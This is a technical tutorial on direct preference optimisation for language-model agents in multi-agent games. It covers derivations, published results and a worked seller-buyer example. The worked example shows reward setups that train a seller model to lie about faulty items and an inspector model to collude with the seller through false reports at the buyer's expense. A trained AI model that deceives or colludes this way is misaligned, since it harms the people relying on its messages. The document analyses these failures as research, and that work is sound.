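# Preference-based fine-tuning of language-model agents in multi-agent games

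## Background: games played in messages, and direct preference optimisation

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on pairs of outputs in which the better one is labelled, so that the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like it. Developers have used labels from people to make models better at summarising texts and following instructions. The method can also train a model to play games in which the moves are messages: negotiations, debates, and hidden-role games such as Werewolf, where a few players secretly work against the rest. In a game, the labels can come from the score instead of from people. One message is better than another if its sender can expect a higher payoff.

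A widely used method for learning from such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They designed it for single replies to single prompts. A game lasts many turns, each player knows only part of the situation, and much of the text comes from someone else. Trainers have to account for these differences when they build the pairs.

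### A conversation as a game

Game theorists call a game with turns and hidden information an extensive-form game, and they picture it as a tree. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, fitted conversations between two language models into this form. It needs:

- a set of players, plus a pretend player called chance, which settles whatever nobody chooses (who starts with what, for instance)
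- histories, each a complete record of the moves since the start, including chance's
- a rule for whose turn it is, and which moves that player has
- end points, where the players have struck a deal or run out of messages
- a payoff for each player at each end point.

One of their games is a fruit trade. Alina and Elroy each hold two apples, a banana, a blueberry and two kiwis. Both value an apple at 6, a banana at 5, and a blueberry or a kiwi at 1, but neither knows the other's basket or valuations. Alina has refused to swap two apples for Elroy's banana. Elroy now offers the banana for two kiwis. If the trade goes through, Alina receives fruit worth 5 and gives up fruit worth 2, so her payoff is +3. Elroy's is −3, which is worse than not trading.

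In this framework, a player's move is to pick an instruction from a short list, such as to use a calm, assertive or submissive tone. The language model then writes the message, which counts as a chance event. This keeps the game tree small enough for standard game-solving software. Gemp and colleagues put the solver's choice into the prompt and did not change the language model's weights. Preference training has to treat the message itself as the move, because it changes the probability of the message. Nobody can list every possible message, so trainers sample a few and compare those.

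The payoffs can also be wrong. Gemp and colleagues had a language model read each conversation and work them out. In tests with known answers, their larger model got the sign of the payoff wrong in 2% of fruit-trading cases and 12% of meeting-scheduling cases. In one unfinished negotiation, it made up a swap of six kiwis for four blueberries and scored that. A training method that relies on these payoffs will reinforce such mistakes.

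An information state is everything one player knows when it chooses, which includes its private information and all it has seen so far. Elroy's contains the basket, its own valuations and the thread of messages. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (Srinivasan, Lanctot and colleagues, 2018) formally defines an information state as the set of all histories that fit the player's observations. In poker, the histories in one information state differ only in the cards the opponents hold. In the fruit trade, Elroy's information state includes one history in which Alina values a banana at 5 and another in which she values it at 9, with the same thread in both. Elroy cannot tell these histories apart, so it has to play the same way in both.

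A language model's information state is its prompt, so the software that runs the game must give each player a separate prompt. *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025), a training environment built from conversation games, does this with a "perspective function" that cuts the full transcript down to what one player received and wrote. One model can then play both sides without either side seeing the other's private information.

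### What a message is worth

Write $s$ for an information state of player $i$, $m$ for a message and $u_i$ for the player's payoff at the end. The message value is

$$Q_i(s,m)=\sum_{h\in s}\Pr(h\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i\mid h,m\big]$$

The sum is over the histories $h$ that the player cannot tell apart. The expectation is over everything that may follow $m$ if all players, including $i$, continue to play as they currently do.

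Suppose Elroy considers asking for one apple in return for the banana, a trade that would give him a payoff of +1. An Alina with the valuations above would lose by this trade and refuse it, but one who values bananas more would accept. If the Alinas who accept carry 40% of the weight, and a refusal ends the conversation with no trade, the message has an expected payoff of 0.4. The offer to take two kiwis might be accepted 90% of the time, which would give it an expected payoff of −2.7.

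The weights $\Pr(h\mid s)$ depend on how the other players behave. Alina's refusal to part with two apples is evidence about Alina's valuations, and it shifts weight towards histories in which refusing made sense. Elroy's own earlier choices drop out, as Srinivasan and colleagues show, because they are the same in every history within $s$. (Counterfactual regret minimisation, a family of algorithms best known from poker, works with the same quantity multiplied by the chance that the other players and the deal lead to $s$ at all, which leaves the ranking of two messages at $s$ unchanged.)

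In practice, trainers estimate a message's value by averaging the outcomes of a few rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game to its end. This average has sampling error. If every rollout keeps the hidden facts of one actual game, the average estimates the message's value for that history only, not for the whole information state.

The value of a message also changes as the agents train. If Alina learns to refuse lopsided offers, every offer Elroy might make changes in value, even though the rules and baskets stay the same. A ranking of messages therefore holds for only one stage of training, so trainers who run more than one round need new rollouts for each round.

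### Individual and joint reward

The message value can use a payoff other than the player's own. Individual reward means training each player on its own payoff, $u_i$. Joint reward means training several players on one shared score, such as the sum of $u_j$ over a group of players. A definition of joint reward must always list the players in the group, because a score shared by two players may leave out a third whom their deal affects.

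The choice between individual and joint reward can reverse the ranking of two actions. On individual reward, Elroy's kiwi offer scores lower than silence whenever Alina might accept it. On joint reward, the sum of both players' payoffs, a completed trade scores 3 − 3 = 0, the same as no trade, so training does not discourage the offer. If Alina valued the banana at 9, the trade would bring Alina +7 and Elroy −3, a joint score of +4, and joint reward would train Elroy to make the offer despite losing on the trade.

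*Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (2020) makes the corresponding distinction between general-sum games, where each player may have a different reward, and purely collaborative ones. In a collaborative game, individual and joint reward are the same. For example, in Taboo, a word game included in *Playpen*, one player describes a word without using certain forbidden words, the other guesses it, and they succeed or fail together. There is still the problem of credit assignment, which is working out whose message produced the shared result.

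A reward can also have several parts, such as different measures of quality. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) applies DPO to both agents in a coaching dialogue, using pairs in which one utterance dominates the other across the measures. It therefore doesn't need weights to add the measures into a single score.

### Deriving the DPO loss

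At information state $s$ a player sends message $m$ with probability $\pi(m\mid s)$. Let $r(s,m)$ be the reward for doing so, which in a game is the message value. Training should raise the average reward while keeping the model close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\big[r(s,m)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

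The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty preserves some variety in the output and keeps the model from producing text on which a learned reward is unreliable.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(m\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,m)}{\beta}\right)$$

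The formula multiplies each message's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The normalising term $Z(s)$ is the sum of these products over all messages, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. If one message's reward is a point higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

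The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(s)$ is a sum over every message the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

$$r(s,m)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(m\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

Preferences come in through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that message $m_w$ wins against $m_l$ at $\sigma\big(r(s,m_w)-r(s,m_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Equal rewards make the contest a coin toss, and a gap of 2 gives the better message an 88% chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters, and both contain the same $\beta\log Z(s)$. It cancels. What is left contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute, and the DPO loss is its negative logarithm, averaged over all pairs:

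$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(m_w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m_w\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(m_l\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m_l\mid s)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the model equals its reference copy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Each update pushes the probability of $m_w$ up and that of $m_l$ down. The push is strongest on pairs the model still ranks wrongly and weakens as the model learns to rank them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

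The Bradley–Terry model assumes that either message can win a comparison, and that the better one wins more often as the gap in value grows. If a program always prefers the message with the higher value, its labels no longer reflect the size of the gap. A gap of 0.1 and a gap of 5 produce the same label, and the loss treats them alike.

### Why both messages must answer the same prompt

Suppose a trainer compares message $m$ at information state $s$ with message $m'$ at a different information state $s'$. The difference in reward is now

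$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(m\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(m'\mid s')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(m'\mid s')}+\beta\big(\log Z(s)-\log Z(s')\big)$$

and the last part does not go away. It has a plain meaning. $Z(s)$ is high when the messages a player would ordinarily send from $s$ earn well, so $\beta\log Z(s)$ measures how good the position is. A loss that ignores it credits the message with the luck of the position.

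Trainers form each preference pair within one information state, which includes the player's private valuations as well as the public thread. Suppose two games have the same messages so far, but Elroy values an apple at 6 in one and at 20 in the other. Asking for one apple in return for the banana can bring +1 in the first game and +15 in the second. A pair made of messages from both games would mostly reflect which Elroy values apples more. The prompts also differ, because each contains Elroy's private valuations, so the normalising terms differ too. For the same reasons, messages from two different players never belong in the same pair.

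The cancellation loses no useful information. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same optimal model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. A player can therefore choose what to say at $s$ without knowing how good $s$ is.

Using the message value as the reward turns each information state into a one-shot choice, because that value summarises the rest of the game in a single number. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) show in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that the exact solution for a multi-turn problem has this same form at every step. However, their value assumes that the player will also act optimally later on, whereas a rollout shows how the player acts now. DPO on message values is therefore an improvement step to repeat with new rollouts, and a single round should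 not be expected to produce optimal play.

### Comparing whole conversations

Rollouts from every information state take a lot of compute. A method that needs less is to play two games from the same starting prompt, compare the final scores, and treat everything the player wrote in the higher-scoring game as preferred. However, sharing a starting prompt does not guarantee that the normalising term still cancels.

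For a single reply it does. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, redid the derivation word-piece by word-piece and found that the values of all the intermediate states drop out, leaving only the value of the starting state, which both replies share. The argument relies on each state following with certainty from the one before: the old text plus whatever the model just added. In a conversation someone else's reply comes in between. Xiong and colleagues worked through that case, and a leftover term appears:

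$$C=\sum_{t}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the player's position. Each bracket measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the other side's reply was than the player could have expected. Xiong and colleagues' own agents solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, whose output follows from the code, so the brackets are zero. The brackets are not zero when the other side is a human or another language model, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the loss is then biased. If Elroy tries two equally good openings and Alina happens to accept only one, training on the pair favours everything Elroy wrote in the game where she accepted. Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the leftover term with a separate value network, but leave that to later research.

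*DynSess* (2026), a method for role-playing agents, compares stretches of several turns that follow the same opening. Its loss counts only the character's words and skips the simulated user's, because otherwise the model would learn to write its partner's lines. But leaving those words out of the loss does not stop chance differences in the partner's replies from affecting which stretch wins.

Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) also argue in *SDPO* that comparing whole conversations marks every message in the losing one as bad, even though many of them are usually good.

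Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, went after the normalising term itself. A penalty on what the player says at each state produces a separate $Z(s)$ for every state along the way, and two conversations that pass through different states have different ones. Their method, DMPO, puts the penalty on the occupancy measure instead, the discounted frequency with which a player arrives at a state and sends a particular message there. This is one distribution over all combinations of state and message, so it has one constant $Z$. A six-turn conversation still contains that constant six times and a four-turn conversation four times. DMPO therefore divides each conversation's discounted total by the sum of its discount weights, after which $\log Z$ counts once on each side and cancels. The result is a DPO loss over whole conversations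 in which turn $t$ of $T$ (counting from zero) has the weight

$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^{t}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For three turns and $\gamma=0.5$ the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. Early messages count most, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero only the opening message is left.

The measured gains over DPO were mostly small. With noisy losing examples, DMPO raised the average reward of a Llama 2 model from 0.641 to 0.666 on a simulated shopping site, but on familiar household tasks it scored 0.433, below DPO's 0.474. None of the test tasks had a second player. Shi and colleagues also describe their loss as an approximation, since the ideal occupancy measure may be unattainable. The next state depends on the environment's response as well as the player's choice, which is much the same obstacle that Xiong and colleagues faced.

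Ma and colleagues object that DMPO applies the discount twice and gives no proof for the length correction. They instead train on pairs of conversation segments of equal length. GPT-4o identifies a weak turn in a poor conversation, and the player restarts five times from just before that turn. They then pair a segment from the best restart with an equally long segment of the original. They tested this on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of social conversations with private goals in which GPT-4o rates goal completion from 0 to 10. In conversations between copies of the same model, the starting model scored 7.81, single-turn DPO 7.95, DMPO 8.28 and equal-length segments 8.56. Training collapsed with some unequal lengths.

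On this benchmark, whole-conversation pairs beat single-turn pairs, despite the theory. But the comparison does not quite test message values, because the single-turn label came from the best of five restarts rather than an average over rollouts. The best restart may have scored well because of a lucky reply or something the player said later. Using segments of equal length does not remove the luck in the replies within them either.

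### Group relative policy optimisation

Some experiments on games use reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs, most often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt from the current model, scores each one, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average while lowering the probability of the rest. The average replaces the critic, a second network that other methods train to predict rewards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists GRPO among the methods that save memory and computation by removing the critic.

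Horst and colleagues tried both approaches on conversation games with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate transcripts of successful games, then applied DPO to pairs of either whole dialogues or single turns that shared a history. For GRPO, the model played each game eight times from the same start. The scores, out of 100, combine how often the model kept to the rules with how well it played.

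| Training | New rounds of the training games | Games not in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.1 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on whole dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 |

Training on single turns gave slightly better results than training on whole dialogues, but it used more than eight times as many pairs. Both DPO models did worse than the fine-tuned model they started from, and only GRPO improved play on unfamiliar games. This is weak evidence against DPO in general, because Horst and colleagues did not use rollouts to estimate the value of each turn and assumed that every turn in a successful dialogue was good. Their pairs also came from transcripts by many different models, whereas GRPO learned from the model's own games. Ma and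 colleagues found that the source of the training conversations matters. Winning conversations supplied by GPT-4-turbo scored higher than the model's own, but the model trained on them scored 8.11, compared with 8.42 when it was trained on its own.

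## A worked example: from sampled messages to training data for each player

Ma and colleagues labelled a turn by its best restart, and Horst and colleagues by whether the whole dialogue succeeded. Labels based on averaged rollouts take more work to make. A small invented game shows how it is done, with numbers simple enough to check by hand.

A seller has one item, which is good or faulty with equal chance, and only the seller knows which. The seller sends one of two messages, "it works" or "it has a fault", and the buyer then buys or declines. If the buyer buys, the seller gets 3, and the buyer gets +4 if the item is good or −5 if it is faulty. If the buyer declines, both get 0.

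Before training, the buyer buys with probability 0.8 after "it works" and 0.3 after "it has a fault". The seller says "it works" for every good item and for 20% of the faulty ones. This 20% is its lie rate.

When the item is faulty, the lie is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the seller and the truth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The other message values follow in the same way:

| Item | Message | Seller | Buyer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
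| Faulty | "It works" | 2.4 | −4.0 | −1.6 |
| Faulty | "It has a fault" | 0.9 | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Good | "It works" | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Good | "It has a fault" | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

If the item is faulty, the lie ranks first by individual reward, but the truth ranks first by the joint reward of seller and buyer. The buyer loses more from the sale of a faulty item than the seller gains, and the truth leads to fewer such sales. If the item is good, both rewards give the same ranking.

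Joint reward favours honesty only when lying lowers the sum of the players' rewards. If the buyer lost only 2 on a faulty item, each such sale would add 1 to the sum, and joint reward too would train the seller to lie.

### The procedure

Training on averaged rollouts takes seven steps, which the trainer repeats in a loop.

1. Pick an information state. The trainer lets the current models play and stops a game at some player's turn, here the seller's with a faulty item. The prompt contains the rules, the item's condition and any messages so far.
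2. Sample messages from that player's current model. Two samples from this seller differ only 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and two identical messages make no pair. Four samples include both messages 59% of the time.
3. Roll out. After each message, the current models play the game to its end, several times over. In this game a rollout is a single decision by the buyer.
4. Average the reward over each message's rollouts. Individual reward uses the seller's payoff, and joint reward a score over a stated list of players. The same rollouts serve for both if the software records everyone's payoff.
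5. Pair the messages and mark the one with the higher average as better.
6. Train that player. The pair goes to the seller's model, with the seller's prompt. The buyer needs pairs of its own, which start from what the buyer knows ("the seller says it works") and contain the replies "buy" and "decline".
7. Resample. The trainer goes back to the first step with the updated models and discards or re-labels the old pairs.

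If one language model plays both sides, both sets of pairs update the same weights.

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* applies a version of this procedure to a coach and a simulated client. At a chosen turn, the coach's model writes several candidate utterances, the client's model writes several replies to each, and the branching continues. A separate language model scores every coach utterance from 1 to 5 on three measures of quality. The value of an utterance is its own score plus the discounted average value of the branches below it, so an ordinary-looking question can have a high value if it leads to a good conversation.

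One tree supplies preference pairs for both players. The coach trains on pairs that favour high values, and the client trains on pairs that favour low values, which teaches the client to be difficult. The players therefore have individual rewards with opposite signs. Each round starts by growing new trees with the coach and client from the previous round.

### How many rollouts a label needs

Suppose the trainer runs one rollout per message on the faulty item. The pair is ranked in the wrong order if the truth leads to a sale and the lie doesn't, which happens 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. The messages tie if both lead to a sale (24%) or neither does (14%), so 38% of pairs have no winner. The remaining 56% are ranked in the right order.

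With four rollouts per message, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order falls to 2.6% and the share of ties to 8.6%. If the trainer discards ties, 9.7% of the remaining labels are wrong with one rollout and 2.9% with four. Using the joint reward of seller and buyer gives the same error rates here, because each sale of a faulty item changes that score by the same amount, −2.

Errors are much more common when two messages are close in value. If the buyer bought 80% of the time after one message and 70% after another, a single rollout of each would put 37% of the untied pairs in the wrong order.

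Training can still work when some labels are wrong. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study what happens when a fixed share of labels is flipped at random. They prove that if the examples are well separated and numerous, the trained model still ranks almost all new pairs correctly, even as the share of flipped labels rises towards a half. If the examples are poorly separated, many more are needed for the same accuracy. A similar guarantee holds when labels flip more often the closer the two rewards are, as they do with rollout errors.

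This helps in the seller's game, because the same two messages keep recurring and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. In a free conversation, most information states occur only once, so the model has to recognise that different situations call for the same kind of message before their labels can correct each other. Im and Li also measure only whether the model ranks a pair correctly, not how much the training changes the player's behaviour, which depends on the form of the label.

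### Hard and soft labels

A hard label records only which message did better. A soft label also records by how much. It turns the difference in value into a probability:

$$p=\sigma\big(\gamma\,[Q(s,m)-Q(s,m')]\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how large a difference must be before the label approaches certainty. With $\gamma=1$, the seller's difference of 1.5 gives the lie a label of 0.82. An infinite $\gamma$ makes every soft label hard. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) train debaters with labels of this form in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

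For a soft label, the loss is the cross-entropy between $p$ and the preference that the model currently implies:

$$L=-p\log\hat p-(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the $\sigma(\ldots)$ term of the ordinary DPO loss, with $m$ in place of the better message and $m'$ in place of the worse one. Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary DPO loss.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out a standard result about such losses: over many labels for the same pair, the loss is lowest where $\hat p$ equals the average label. That fixes where training ends if it runs to completion. Write $\bar p$ for the average label in favour of the lie. Then

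$$\frac{\pi(\text{lie})}{\pi(\text{truth})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{lie})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{truth})}\left(\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The seller's initial odds of lying are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. With $\beta=0.5$ and a soft label based on exact message values, training multiplies these odds by $e^{1.5/0.5}=e^3\approx 20.09$. The new odds are 5.02, which is a lie rate of 83.4%. With $\gamma=1$, this matches the exact solution from which DPO is derived.

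Rollouts supply estimates instead of exact values, and the estimates shift the end point. These are the lie rates at which a fully trained seller would arrive:

| Rollouts per message | Hard labels, ties thrown away | Soft labels, ties kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | over 99% | 77% |
| Exact values | approaches 100% | 83% |

Better estimates push the hard-label seller closer to always lying. If every label marks the lie as better, the loss keeps falling as the lie rate approaches 100%. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for pairs in which no response appears twice. The paper notes that a larger $\beta$ can slow the model's approach to the extreme but cannot change where it ends up. With one rollout, wrong labels hold the lie rate at 96%, but that limit reflects how often the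 rollouts produce wrong labels and has little to do with how much better the lie is.

Soft labels have the opposite problem. A single rollout of each message gives a difference of 3, 0 or −3, and the S-shaped function $\sigma$ flattens large differences. The labels average 0.73 instead of 0.82, so the seller stops at 64%, below the 83% that the true values justify. Much of this shortfall comes from ties, which each add a label of 0.5. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that labels near 0.5 can cause unnecessary updates, and shrinks the influence of such pairs towards zero. But the ties are informative in the seller's game. If the trainer keeps the soft labels but discards the ties, the seller ends at 91%, which is too high.

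Fisch and colleagues propose a loss without $\sigma$. It trains the model to match the difference in $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ between two messages to the difference in their rewards, penalizing the squared error. Their rewards come from a trained reward model, but averages over rollouts could replace them. Squared error is lowest at the mean, and the mean of the single-rollout differences is 0.56 × 3 − 0.06 × 3 = 1.5, which is correct. Given enough pairs, the seller would therefore end at 83% with any number of rollouts.

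With more than two messages, hard labels can also become inconsistent. DPO in effect gives each message a single score. Wills and colleagues point out that, for any three messages, the log-odds of preferring A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore add up to zero. Differences between exact message values always meet this condition, but log-odds based on how often messages beat each other may not. Wills and colleagues show that a larger model cannot remove the resulting error.

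Another danger is that the loss constrains only the ratio between the two messages in a pair. A seller that lies 5% of the time, tells the truth 1% of the time and otherwise changes the subject fits the labels about as well as one that lies 83% of the time and tells the truth 17% of the time. The invented seller can't change the subject because it can only lie or tell the truth, but a language model can send many other messages. Fisch and colleagues show that the lowest-loss solutions can include models that give nearly all their probability to responses absent from the training data.

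In ordinary use, the choice between hard and soft labels seems to matter less than the theory suggests. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models on single replies, with a large reward model as the judge. They describe a hard label as targeting an infinite difference in reward. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat its starting point in 81.7% of comparisons after training with hard labels and 78.7% with soft ones, while the figures for the 8-billion-parameter model were 70.5% and 69.1%. But they chose the best checkpoint on separate prompts, so the hard-label models did not have to run to their end point. Their judge also stayed the same throughout, whereas a buyer may respond to a seller who lies more.

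### When the other player changes

How much the buyer should trust "it works" depends on the lie rate, $\ell$. For every 100 good items there are on average 100 faulty ones, so the buyer hears "it works" $100+100\ell$ times. If it always buys, it gains 4 on each good item and loses 5 on each faulty one. The average per purchase is

$$\frac{4-5\ell}{1+\ell}$$

Buying is worth 2.5 to the buyer at the original lie rate of 0.2 and nothing at 0.8, so the buyer should stop if the rate goes any higher. Training on soft labels raised the seller's lie rate to 0.834, where the buyer loses 0.09 per purchase on average. The seller passed the 0.8 threshold even though it trained on correct values and had a limit on how far it could move. Those values were calculated on the assumption that the buyer would keep buying 80% of the time.

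Suppose the trainer builds both players' preference pairs from the same batch of games and then updates both players. The seller lied 20% of the time in those games, so buying after "it works" is worth 2.5 in the buyer's data. With the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, soft labels raise the buyer's purchase rate from 80% to 99.8%, while the seller's update makes it lie often enough that buying becomes a loss.

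Suppose the trainer updates the seller first and plays new games before updating the buyer. The buyer's data then show the loss of 0.09, and its purchase rate falls from 80% to 77%. The correction is in the right direction, but small because the loss is small.

*TeamTR* (2026) describes this problem in teams of language models that share one conversation. Updating one player changes the situations the next player faces. If all the rollouts were sampled before the first update, the mismatch accumulates from player to player, and *TeamTR* shows that the resulting penalty can grow quadratically. *TeamTR* instead trains each player on conversations from the partly updated team, which requires more sampling.

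But older data can steady the training. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) identifies noisy reward estimates and shifting training targets as two difficulties, and keeps a store of samples from different stages of training, partly for stability. That method is for cooperating players. In the seller's game, training on a store with equal numbers of old and new soft-labelled pairs would raise the buyer's purchase rate to 96%, although the new pairs alone would lower it.

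The seller's data also become outdated. The lie is worth more than the truth only while the buyer buys more often after "it works" than after "it has a fault". If the purchase rate after "it works" fell to 0.2 and the rate after "it has a fault" stayed at 0.3, the lie would be worth 0.6 and the truth 0.9. Every earlier pair for a faulty item would then favour the lie, the less valuable message.

Fresh rollouts keep the labels accurate but do not guarantee a good result. Under individual reward, the seller benefits from sending whichever message sells more often, whether the item is good or faulty. The buyer then learns nothing from the message and loses 0.5 on average by buying. If each player plays its best response to the other, no items are sold. If the seller were honest and the buyer bought only when told "it works", the seller would earn 1.5 per game and the buyer 2.

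Sun and colleagues found steady gains from repeating the procedure on single replies. After three rounds of training on the current model's own samples, their larger model won 93.8% of comparisons with its starting version on unfamiliar prompts, up from 85.5% after one round. Each round can build on the last when the judge is fixed, but in a game between a seller and a buyer, training one player can undo the other's progress.

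### What a fork leaves unchanged

The easiest way to run rollouts is to fork a real game, which means copying it at some player's turn, inserting each candidate message and letting the models play on. Each rollout resamples the later moves but keeps the original game's hidden information. This does no harm at the seller's turn, because the seller knows the item's condition and the buyer has no secrets. It does matter at the buyer's turn, because the buyer doesn't know the item's condition.

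When the seller with the 83.4% lie rate says "it works", the item is good in 54.5% of games. If the trainer forks one of these games after the message, "buy" earns 4 and "decline" earns 0 in every rollout, however many are run, because each copy contains the same good item. In the other 45.5% of games, "buy" loses 5 every time.

With one hard label per game, 54.5% of the labels favour buying, although buying loses 0.09 on average. Training on these labels raises the purchase rate from 80% to 85% because they favour the message that wins more often over the one with the higher average.

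Soft labels do not solve this if the trainer computes them separately for each game. With $\gamma=1$, a gain of 4 gives a label of 0.98 and a loss of 5 gives 0.007. These are almost as extreme as hard labels, so they barely reflect that the loss is larger than the gain. The purchase rate rises to 84%. Averaging the payoffs over both kinds of game before computing the label gives the correct −0.09 and brings the rate down to 77%.

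*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the same effect in human feedback. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the model's input. In one example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to leave the grant out, although the few who need it would gain far more than the others lose.

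Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning of this kind ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The buyer's choice doesn't meet that condition, since "decline" always pays 0 and "buy" pays +4 or −5. They also prove that no method can always recover the averages from comparisons alone. Regression on the numerical values does recover them.

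This gives trainers of game-playing models an advantage over people who collect votes, because a game produces payoffs as well as winners. They still have to average over the right set of hidden pasts. They can group games where the player has the same information state, which is easy with two messages but rarely possible with free text. They can also redraw the hidden facts and weight each version by how likely the other player would have been to send the messages that the player saw. Here a good item gets weight 1 and a faulty one 0.834, which again gives −0.09. In self-play the trainer has the seller's model and can compute these weights. A third option is the squared-error loss, which can use the payoff difference from each fork directly because the errors average out over many forks.

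### Whose rewards the score includes

Joint reward changes the listener's labels as well as the speaker's. Suppose the seller trains on its own payoff and reaches the 83.4% lie rate, but the buyer trains on the sum of both payoffs. A good sale adds 7 to that sum and a faulty one subtracts 2, so buying after "it works" adds 2.9 to the joint score on average, even though it lowers the buyer's own payoff. Buying would still add 2.5 if the seller lied about every faulty item, so this buyer would never learn to stop.

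Now let an inspector speak in the seller's place. The inspector knows the item's condition, sends one of the same two messages and earns 1 for a true report. The buyer reacts as it did at the start, with purchase rates of 0.8 and 0.3. For a faulty item, the value of the inspector's message depends on whose payoffs the trainer adds up:

| Players in the score | "It works" (false) | "It has a fault" (true) | Better message |
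|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 0 | 1 | true |
| Inspector and seller | 2.4 | 1.9 | false |
| Inspector and buyer | −4.0 | −0.5 | true |
| Inspector, seller and buyer | −1.6 | 0.4 | true |

Only the list of players differs between the rows; the rules, the messages and the buyer's behaviour are the same. An inspector who shares a score with the seller gives up its own fee of 1 to earn the seller another 1.5, and the buyer's expected loss grows from 1.5 to 4. This fits the definition of collusion, which is coordination that benefits some players at the expense of others. The shared score is enough to bring it about, even though the inspector and the seller never exchange a message.

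Raising the fee for a true report above 1.5 would give the truth a higher inspector-and-seller score than the lie, because the lie raises the seller's expected income by 1.5. The fee needed depends on how the buyer responds to the report. If the buyer always bought after "it works" and never after "it has a fault", the fee would have to exceed 3.

Whether the labels are soft or hard also affects how bad the result is. Suppose the inspector starts with a lie rate of 20%, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.5$ as before. Soft labels from exact values raise the rate to 40% under the score shared with the seller, but lower it to 3% under the inspector's own reward and to below 1% under the score for all three. Hard labels from exact values would push it towards 100% in the first case and towards zero in the other two, because they ignore the size of the advantage, which is only 0.5 for the lie under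 the score shared with the seller.

An advantage this small is also hard to measure. The score for inspector and seller ranks the true report higher 44% of the time with one rollout per message, and 32% of the time with four. A trainer who looked at a few of these pairs could easily miss that the score rewards false reports, but a model trained on thousands of them would still learn to favor false reports.

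## Debate: pairs of speeches valued by a judge

In a debate, a judge sets the payoffs, rather than a fixed table as in the seller's game. Two players defend opposite answers to a question, and each earns a higher payoff the more it convinces the judge. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems on this game for tasks where the supervisor knows less than the system. A judge who could not work out the answer alone might still see which side has the better case.

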